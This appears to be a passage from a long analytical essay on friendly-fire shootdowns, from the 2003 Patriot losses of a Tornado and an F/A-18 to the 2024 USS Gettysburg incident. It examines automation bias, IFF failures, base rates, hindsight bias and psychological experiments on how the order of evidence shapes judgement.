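Silence may have been weak evidence of a missile in any case. Missiles never answer, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft if one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, but only five times as likely if one in five fails. Those failure rates are invented, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

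The battery had almost no other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to the wider air picture and reached battalion headquarters by voice radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy argues that Mode 1 would have given the crew a second check, but if the power supply had failed, the transponder may have been unable to answer in that mode either.

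The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

| Contributory factor | The board's finding |
|---|---|
| Criteria for classifying missiles | Much too loose for the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | Too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
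| Autonomous operation | The crew lacked the wider air picture |
| The battery's IFF procedures | No Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | A fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | The return route took no account of where Patriot missiles could reach |
| Orders and instructions | Misleading guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF |

US Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, gave a narrower account. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). By the board's reasoning, the misidentification would not have happened without the transponder failure, but that failure was an ordinary fault that the battery's procedures should have allowed for. BBC News's *RAF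 Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that the coroner at the 2006 inquest called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable".

### One minute to decide

The board's most important finding for early commitment was that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A jet approaching a runway has to level off, while a missile diving at a radar continues to its target. The next part of the track would therefore have distinguished a missile from a jet much better than the part the crew had already seen.

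This was a case of acting before the evidence arrived, unlike that of the *Vincennes*, whose consoles already showed the climb.

The board put the crew's time to decide at about one minute, and The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) gives 60 seconds. The Cove's article also gives one minute for the decision. Its three-minute figure covers the whole interval from when the jet was labelled a missile to when it was destroyed, including the Patriot missile's flight.

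Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds, a third figure that differs from the board's. He mentions it in passing while discussing how fast crews must respond to ballistic missiles, and does not explain how he arrived at it. The board's figure is better to use because the board's task was to establish what happened in this engagement.

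McCarthy doubts that even a minute would have been enough for the crew to reach headquarters through the voice relay and learn that the track was friendly. He thinks headquarters could have used the relay beforehand to have the crew enter narrower missile criteria by hand. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming at the battery. Based on the board's finding, a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but the crew could not have known that in advance, and the Army had not taught them what a false alarm looked like.

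### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over central Iraq. Central Command summarised its inquiry 20 months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened. One Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its flight path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, also took the jet for a missile. Its crew decided it was heading for them and the troops they were defending.

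According to the summary, the matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles were then launched.

The Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and the soldiers violated proper procedures for reaching it. The difference matters because Hawley says nobody at the command centre meant to fire at that moment.

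After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the officer directing the battle at the command centre saw a missile track and said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare for a shot, but because the battery was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

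*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) had given a similar account 13 years earlier. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had lived with the battalion before and during the invasion. His unnamed Army sources said an officer's order to bring the launchers up had set off an automated launch. They also said that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but that the missiles launched before anyone checked.

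An Army board later decided that the officer had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. White's father gave an account that supports Hawley. He said Navy officials had told him that his son radioed seeing two missiles launch, and he said the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

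### Whether the second report was independent

When two batteries both report a missile, their agreement is strong evidence only if the second would probably have disagreed had the first been wrong. Central Command says the second battery detected the jet itself, which would rule out some errors, such as a fault in one radar set or one operator's mistake.

Agreement from a second battery would not rule out an error that affected both, because the batteries used the same type of system. If one computer classified an aircraft as a missile, the other was likely to do the same. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, and no aircraft had been misclassified. When the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to find the supposed target, it found White's jet instead.

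In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sketched how two similar radars in the same operating mode could create a false ballistic missile while tracking one real aircraft. His explanation was a guess, but if it was right, a second radar nearby could help cause the error that its crew then appeared to confirm.

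The command centre had designated a missile track before the second battery made its report, which raises a further doubt. According to Riggs, the symbol on that battery's screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The crew had seen false tracks before, and Riggs's sources said that this one did not resemble them. The predicted impact point looked like new evidence, but if the computer had calculated it from a false track, it depended on the missile label and could not confirm it.

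The public evidence is not enough to determine how much the first report influenced the second, but it gives good reason to give the two much less weight than two independent observations.

### How often the label "missile" was right

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, and judged eight to be successes and the other a probable success. The Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That training would suit a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile engagement.

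At that ratio, even a very accurate system produces many false missile labels relative to true ones. Assume, for illustration, that the computer labels every real missile correctly and mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. In 41,000 flights, it would produce about 4 false missile labels and 9 true ones, so about 69% of its missile labels would be correct.

| Assumed rate of false labels | False labels in 41,000 flights | Share of "missile" labels that are right |
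|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 41 | 18% |

The true rate could have been much worse than the middle row. Riggs later reported that ghost missiles had appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). That count can't be converted directly into a rate per flight, because some ghosts appeared before the war and many corresponded to no aircraft. But if there were 200 ghosts and nine real missiles, a missile symbol would have been right about 4% of the time. The average also leaves out differences between places. Intelligence officers had warned of heavy missile attacks around Karbala, so crews there had reason to think a real missile was more likely.

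The average probably overstates the reliability of the Tornado's label, anti-radiation missile. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and US Patriot units never engaged a genuine anti-radiation missile. The label was therefore wrong the only time a crew fired at a target that carried it.

The example also shows that the second battery's report on 2 April justified the operators' growing confidence only to the extent that the two systems could fail independently. After one label, the odds of a real missile are 9 to 4. If the second battery's errors were independent of the first's and equally rare, its agreement would multiply the odds by 10,000, to 22,500 to 1. If it repeated the first battery's mistake half the time, the odds would rise only to 9 to 2, a probability of 82%. If it always repeated the mistake, the odds would stay at 9 to 4.

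A 69% chance of a real missile can still justify firing, depending on how bad each possible mistake would be. Because the missiles might have carried chemical warheads, many commanders would have judged failing to shoot at a real one to be worse than a wrongful shot. The base rate therefore shows that the crews needed to know roughly how often the label was wrong, which the Army had not told them, but not that they should never have fired on it.

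### Training crews to trust the system

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them killed friendly airmen. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the branch had reached this position. He was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

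Hawley traced the problem to well before the 2003 war. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the fault and the warning did not reach the training courses. After the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army believed that Patriot had done well, the branch's culture favoured "trusting the system without question". Instructors drilled crews in fixed routines, and units passed crews that performed them satisfactorily. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with so little training. Personnel officers also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key crew positions.

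Hawley diagnosed automation bias and blamed the organisation more than the operators, who had done what the Army taught them. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), supports part of this. Its author complained that units' focus on a standard qualification test limited their ability to carry out their missions, and that units in different countries had not told each other about the anomalies they saw. According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

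The study is well informed, but Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he was not a neutral judge of whether events had proved him right. His team also had no comparison group, so it could show that the crews were poorly trained but not how a better-trained crew would have acted with the same screen and the same minute to decide.

The team's two main recommendations were that the Army redesign the system's controls so that soldiers, not the computer, make the final decision to fire, and that it build real expertise in its crews. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for the Armed Forces Journal, that he chose "expertise" over "training" because he wanted people who could think critically about an unfamiliar situation. That takes experienced mentors and years in the job. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and, in an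 unclassified extract that Hawley quotes, for exercises with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The Army adopted the equipment changes more readily than the training ones. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the system cannot fire on a track until an operator explicitly consents. This gives commanders the second check that they had tried to get by keeping launchers on standby. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that identifies objects better.

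Hawley acknowledged in 2017 that instructors were including incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts its label. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient. Hawley's team had built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which experts coach trainees through progressively harder cases. A Patriot unit tried it with good results. The Army then let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

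Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 recurred when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, and again in later tests when events departed from the script. He also thought the 2006 test crews were poorly prepared. Their errors suggest that the new software and controls were not enough on their own, but they are not evidence against the training he recommended, because the crews had not received it.

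### Anchoring or automation bias

The evidence for anchoring is strongest in the F/A-18 case. The first battery labelled the jet a missile, and the command centre and the second battery then interpreted what they saw as the same missile. Confidence grew faster than the evidence warranted. According to Riggs's sources, pressing one button would have shown the target's speed. If the Army board was right, evidence after launch should also have made the officer stop.

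Several facts count against blaming the shootdowns on a failure to revise an early classification. In both cases, the missiles were launched before the most useful evidence reached the decision-makers, so they could not have given it too little weight. The Tornado had not yet changed its flight path, and nobody had opened the F/A-18's speed data. There is also little public evidence that anyone distorted later data to fit the label, as the *Vincennes* investigators suspected had happened on that ship when they wrote of scenario fulfilment. The Patriot operators passed on the incorrect information that the computer displayed.

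That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a misreading in those last seconds could have gone unrecorded. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in the battalion in the F/A-18 case was working, so investigators could not compare what the crews reported with what their screens had shown. Fogarty's analysts had made that comparison using the *Vincennes* tapes.

Automation bias better describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They accepted a machine's wrong label, and their one check used a signal the machine had already used. But reliance is a bias only if it is unwarranted, and the crew had no way to learn how often the label was wrong. The fault lay more with the people who had seen the misclassifications in tests and left them out of the training.

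The F/A-18 case fits the term less well. The officer at the command centre apparently believed the missile label but, on Hawley's account, had not yet decided to fire. The fatal mistake was about what the system would do next. Better judgement about the target would have helped only before the officer gave the order.

According to Riggs, another Patriot crew did question the label. Minutes after White's death, the crew of a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for his wingman's jet change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". They had orders to launch, but they were farther from the supposed threat and had more time, and they held fire while they examined the flight data. Like the *Sides* in 1988, this battery is an imperfect control because it faced less danger, and the story rests on unnamed sources. It does suggest that the speed check could have worked on 2 April. But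 if Hawley is right that the battery that shot White down was tracking a ghost, the speed on its screen might have looked like a missile's.

The next day, after the battery that had shot White down lost contact with the command centre, its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the officers were right not to fire. If one of the 15 had been a real missile, the same distrust would have led them to ignore a correct label.

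## Later shootdowns and the limits of accident investigations

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet flying as a tanker, just after its crew of two had ejected. The other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles.

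The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. It was the most heavily redacted of four reports the Navy released the same day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Press accounts of the investigation disagree in places.

### From "unknown" to "cruise missile"

The crew had good reason to expect missiles, because American aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than anticipated. The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier strike group. But the cruiser had worked with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning the strike, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The watch team in its combat information centre did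 not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

After the Houthi response, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as aircraft returned. Air Force Times reports that observers on the *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

Several systems that could have corrected this belief were failing. The ship's IFF had a fault. Link 16, a data network that friendly aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew also had to reduce the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the group's radar aircraft was having trouble with its radar. Meanwhile, a new watch was taking over.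 The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know about the IFF fault and that the returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

"Unknown" was a fair label for a contact the ship could not identify, and the error was changing it to "missile". Because the ship's own IFF was faulty, a missing reply was weak evidence of a missile, as it may also have been in the Tornado's case. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which suggests the new watch gave the missing reply much more weight than it deserved.

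The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. This seems inconsistent with the IFF fault, which also affected other ships, according to a Navy officer who spoke to reporters. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system.

### Blue tracks and a call to stop shooting

At 23:25 GMT the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then said "Stop shooting at us" on a radio circuit.

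Air Force Times places both launches between 23:25 and 23:26, and WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025) reports that they were 92 seconds apart. If both are right, the second missile was launched after 23:26:30, at least half a minute after the lawyer saw the blue tracks. The published times are not precise enough to show whether the lawyer saw the tracks before the first launch, or whether the radio call came before the second.

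The lawyer belonged to the strike group's staff, not the cruiser's crew. The staff's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, long after both missiles had been fired. Other people called for a ceasefire, but TWZ reports that the calls went "ignored or unheard", so it is unclear whether the crew misjudged this evidence or never noticed it.

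Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This finding is about the group as a whole. On the *Vincennes*, the officer who suspected an airliner stood close enough to tell the captain, whereas in 2024 at least one person who could see a friendly symbol was outside the crew that was firing. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

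### The jet that the cruiser did not shoot

The cruiser targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

| Aircraft | What the cruiser did | How the engagement ended | Evidence that the crew revised the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker | Fired | Crew ejected, missile destroyed the jet | None before the hit |
| Second jet | Fired 92 seconds later | Missile missed | None before launch; accounts differ on what happened afterwards |
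| Third jet | Targeted it, held fire | Someone aboard the cruiser yelled "abort" | The crew changed its action; its reason is not public |

The tanker's crew watched the missile rise and thought it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. The second jet had taken fuel from the tanker shortly before, and its crew saw the explosion. When another missile came, its pilot lit the afterburners and had a hand ready to eject. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water.

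By that account, the pilot's manoeuvre or luck saved the second jet. But *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated". If someone on the cruiser disabled the missile, they changed their mind within seconds of the launch. The aircrew could see where the missile went but not whether the ship had sent it a command, so their account does not rule out that the ship disabled it.

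The third jet is the most likely case of the crew correcting a classification in time. WHRO reports the shout but does not explain what prompted it. The person who shouted may have seen a friendly symbol or heard the radio call and changed their mind about the contact, or may have been passing on an order to cease fire while still believing it was a missile. The crew had also fired on two friendly jets by then, and the evidence of a mistake was much stronger than before the first launch. The episode shows that the crew could stop an engagement, but not that it would have corrected the label on the tanker if it had waited.

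### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, killing no one. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that both governments had acknowledged friendly fire but had given no details, pending an investigation. Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, while others suspected a Patriot battery. In December, the Associated Press's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses."

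None of this shows how anyone classified the F-15Es or whether anyone doubted that classification, so the case can't yet count as an example of early commitment.

The same is true of an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, and was still investigating two days later. The phrase could describe either a wrong label or a correct label followed by a mistake with the weapon.

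### What investigators can recover

Good recordings let investigators establish the order of events and check testimony against the data, as Fogarty's analysts did with the altitudes the *Vincennes* crew remembered. Where the recorders failed, as in one Patriot battalion in 2003, investigators had to rely much more on witnesses.

Memory is a poor substitute because people rebuild it from what they learn later. The tanker's pilot wrote an account for squadron mates, and someone else posted it on social media. Investigators verified the posts, but a witness who had read them before giving evidence would no longer have been an independent source.

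Even a perfect recording of a shootdown covers only that event. Investigators study wrong classifications that ended in disaster, and nobody knows how many wrong classifications crews correct in time.

Inquiries into shootdowns alone cannot show whether dismissing doubts makes a shootdown more likely, because they leave out the cases where crews dismissed a doubt and no shootdown followed. Suppose, as an invented example, that crews mislabel friendly aircraft 1,000 times and correct the label in all but ten cases, which end in shootdowns. Inquiries find that in nine of those ten, someone voiced a doubt and the crew dismissed it. If crews also dismissed an early doubt in 891 of the 990 cases that ended well, the risk of a shootdown was 1% whether they did so or not. If they did so in only 99 of the 990, the risk was about 8% for crews that dismissed a doubt and 0.1% for the rest.

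Cases in which a crew dismissed a doubt and turned out to be right are missing too. If Flight 655 had been an F-14, few people would have asked why Captain Rogers did not follow up the remark "possible COMAIR". A set of only disasters therefore makes revision look safer than it is, because it includes no cases in which a crew wrongly revised its classification and let a real attacker through.

A corrected error can easily escape notice, as in the case of the third jet. Task & Purpose points out that Central Command's first statement on the *Gettysburg* mentioned only the aircraft the cruiser had shot down. The public learned of the "abort" from an investigation that the Navy opened because another jet was lost. More than 30 American warships took part in the Red Sea fighting, and their crews may have caught similar mistakes that led to no inquiry.

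### Judging a decision after the outcome

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them the outcome, not always truthfully, and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely and judged the facts that pointed to it as more relevant. They were largely unaware of this effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

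Hindsight is a reason for caution about one of the *Gettysburg* findings. The investigators judged the captain's decision to shoot against the "totality of information available" to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". But on the night, the captain had only what his team had noticed and passed on, mixed with reports of real drones and missiles. Someone who already knows that the contacts were jets can pick out the signs of a jet much more easily.

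But hindsight can't account for all of the criticism. The lawyer recognised blue tracks during the engagement, and someone aboard the cruiser shouted "abort" before a third launch, so people in some positions could interpret at least some of the evidence at the time. It is less clear whether the captain could have done so before the first launch.

Outcome bias is a separate problem in which people judge the quality of a decision by its outcome, even when the decision-maker could not have known it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to people, including the risks known beforehand. Participants rated the same decision to operate as better when the patient survived.

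The crew of the *Gettysburg* made much the same decision twice in 92 seconds, and the second missile missed by about 100 feet. The miss does not make the second decision any better. If anything, it was worse, since at least one sign that the classification was wrong had appeared by then. The investigators seem not to have judged the decision by its outcome, because they also criticised the failure to stop the second shot.

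### Is "low situational awareness" an explanation?

According to the investigators, the captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next.

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, object to such explanations. They argue that these explanations replace one broad label with another instead of breaking the event into parts that can be examined, and that no observation could prove them wrong. In Dekker's view, investigators who conclude that a crew lost situational awareness are mostly saying that they now know something the crew did not know at the time.

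The objection applies here. If the main evidence for the captain's low awareness is that he fired on friendly jets, then low awareness can't also explain why he fired. It is more informative to ask why the shot seemed sensible. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF was working, and missiles had been attacking the group for hours. If those beliefs had been correct, an unidentified contact heading for the ships would quite likely have been a missile. This account also suggests a specific fix, which is to tell every new watch which sensors are broken.

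"Bias" is also hard to prove wrong as an explanation. Investigators faulted the *Gettysburg*'s sailors for relying too much on the ship's technology. If the sailors had distrusted their screens and let a real missile through, an inquiry could have faulted them for ignoring the technology. "Scenario fulfilment", the *Vincennes* investigators' explanation, is almost as hard to prove wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the concept of situational awareness in a reply to Dekker and Hollnagel, arguing that researchers can measure it separately from how well someone performs. The engineer Mica Endsley developed one method for doing this. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks operators what is going on, and compares their answers with the true state of the simulation. An operator can score well and still make a bad decision, so the measure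 does not depend on the outcome.

Researchers can't pause a real battle to check what the crew perceives, but they can use recordings for a rougher test. If a label distorts what people see, their reports should differ from what their screens showed, mostly in ways that fit the label. The *Vincennes* coordinator's reports that the aircraft was descending fit that pattern, but confusing range with altitude would also explain them.

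For the *Gettysburg*, the most useful record would show what the cruiser's screens displayed before each launch. If the jets stayed "unknown" until the cruiser had fired both missiles, the crew did not misread a friendly symbol but failed to look further. If friendly symbols were already there and operators kept reporting the jets as missiles, that would be strong evidence that they misread the symbols. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, but it does not list them.

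Investigators can tell from recordings that a crew misreported its evidence, but to show that the label caused the error, they would need to compare that crew with crews who never heard the label.

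## Experiments with people: order of evidence, fixation and training

Experiments can supply the comparison group that accident investigations lack. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter came close to doing so in *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964), in which they showed adults pictures of everyday objects that slowly came into focus. Some people started with a very blurred picture and others with a clearer one, but the focusing stopped at the same point for everyone. Those who started with more blur were less likely to recognise the object by then, although they had watched it for longer.

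Bruner and Potter thought that people formed wrong guesses from the blur and found them hard to give up. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* also describes the effect as lasting harm from early mistakes. However, the experimenters did not control what anyone guessed, and looking at a blur for a long time might slow recognition even in someone who has made no guess.

### Whether early or late evidence weighs more

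A crew's evidence usually arrives as separate reports, some of which contradict others. If people stuck to their first label, early reports would influence them more than late ones, an effect psychologists call primacy. The opposite effect, when late reports have more influence, is called recency.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. The analysts worked in pairs, decided which route the enemy was most likely to take, and stated their confidence. They then received three updated reports, each with some items that supported their decision and some that contradicted it. Their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen, and they gave more weight to the supporting items. The same reports could not make every chosen route more likely than the others, so some of the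 analysts must have misread them.

That experiment shows people favouring a decision they have already made, but it did not vary the order of the evidence. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, varied the order for Patriot officers on the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified the aircraft differently and made different decisions about engaging it.

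The direction of the effect varied. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* summarizes the research with Patriot officers, who worked both alone and in two-person teams. The officers gave more weight to the early information when they could explain away the latest information, and more weight to the latest when they could not. Suppose an aircraft that has behaved like a friend suddenly leaves its assigned air corridor. An officer who can attribute this to battle damage may keep the label "friend", but one who can think of no innocent reason may change it to "enemy".

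Perrin, Barnett and Walrath ran a similar test with experienced naval officers in a simulated air-defence task and found a recency effect. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) reports the same effect in family doctors. The doctors read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. They estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain. They thought an ischaemic attack less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning. Both experienced and inexperienced doctors showed the effect.

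Auditors also tend to give too much weight to the latest item in a short series of mixed evidence, although *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced the effect.

Most of these order experiments therefore conflict with the simple anchoring account, in which people keep their first label whatever evidence comes later. Their participants often changed their minds too much. Tolcott's result may differ because the analysts had chosen a route and said how sure they were before the mixed reports came, whereas the doctors only estimated probabilities, some along the way and others just at the end. People may stick to a decision more firmly than to a probability estimate, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

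The order experiments also leave out much of what went wrong on the *Vincennes*. The experimenter shows participants every item and asks for a judgement, which prompts them to think again. Nobody asked Captain Rogers for a new probability estimate after each altitude reading. We can therefore infer little from a recency effect about whether a busy crew will look for late evidence.

### The belief-adjustment model

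Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) tried to explain both kinds of order effect with one formula, in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. They proposed that people take their current belief as an anchor and adjust it for each new item:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the strength of belief after item *k*, from 0 to 1, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly the item seems to count for or against the hypothesis. *R* is the reference point for judging the item. When people judge each item as evidence for or against the hypothesis, *R* is 0 and *s*(*x*ₖ) runs from −1 to +1.

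The weight *w*ₖ depends on the current belief, *S*ₖ₋₁. It is *αS*ₖ₋₁ for an item that counts against the hypothesis and *β*(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for an item in favour, where *α* and *β* measure the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues note in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of contrary information has a greater impact when the anchor, here the current belief, is larger.

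In an invented example, an operator starts at 50% for "hostile" and sees two cues, one for "hostile" and one for "civilian", each with a strength of 0.6. With full sensitivity (*α* = *β* = 1), the hostile cue raises the belief in "hostile" by 0.5 × 0.6, to 80%. The civilian cue then lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6, to 32%. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 20% and then rises to 68%. Under Bayes' rule, these cues would cancel out and leave the operator at 50% in either order.

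| Order of cues | Belief in "hostile" after the first cue | After the second, with full sensitivity | After the second, with sensitivity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, then civilian | 80% | 32% | 70% |
| Civilian, then hostile | 20% | 68% | 30% |

The last column shows how the same formula can produce primacy, where the first cue dominates, if the operator is tired or has largely stopped paying attention by the second cue. In this example the order effect disappears when sensitivity to the second cue is about 0.63, and above that level the later cue has more influence.

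Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency when people give a judgement after each item in a short series. They predicted primacy for long series, because people become less sensitive to new items as the series goes on. They also expected primacy when people read a few simple items and give one judgement at the end, because the first item sets the anchor and people make a single adjustment for all the rest. With complex items, they thought people would update after each item even if nobody asked them to, which would produce recency. The study of family doctors fits this last prediction, since recency appeared even among doctors who gave only one estimate at the end.

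Declining sensitivity may also help explain premature closure. The medical students described earlier read faster and diagnosed less accurately after a distracting opening detail, as if the later details hardly counted.

At least one of the model's predictions failed. If two items both favour the hypothesis and *R* is 0, the remaining doubt is the original doubt multiplied by (1 − *βs*₁)(1 − *βs*₂). This product is the same in either order, so the model predicts no order effect. But Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found recency with consistent as well as conflicting evidence. The size of the effect depended mainly on how much the two items differed in strength.

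Hogarth and Einhorn also allowed a variant that fits this result better, in which *R* is the current belief and people average each new item into it. With a constant weight of one half, the last item makes up half of the final belief and the one before it a quarter, so the later item matters more whenever the two differ. Because the formula has more than one variant, a researcher has to know which one people are using before predicting anything with it.

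### When the label decides what counts as evidence

The belief-adjustment model treats each item of evidence as having a strength that a person then weighs. In *A Data–Frame Theory of Sensemaking*, Gary Klein and colleagues (2007) start instead with the frame, a story, map or diagnosis that connects what someone has observed. A few early cues suggest a frame, which then determines where the person looks and which observations matter. When something does not fit, people can explain it away, or they can add detail to the frame, question it, compare it with a rival, or replace it.

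On this account, a slow climb becomes evidence only once somebody has an explanation in which climbing matters. The Patriot experiments support this idea, because the officers appear to have interpreted the same information differently depending on what had come before. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) describes a related effect: once people start to prefer one option, they judge new information in a way that favours it. The participants faced only hypothetical choices, so this kind of misreading can occur without stress or danger.

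The weakness of the data/frame account is that it is compatible with almost any result. Whether a crew keeps its label or drops it, the account can describe the outcome, either as preserving the frame or as replacing it. To test the account, researchers need to predict which observations people will be able to explain away. Adelman's distinction makes such predictions possible.

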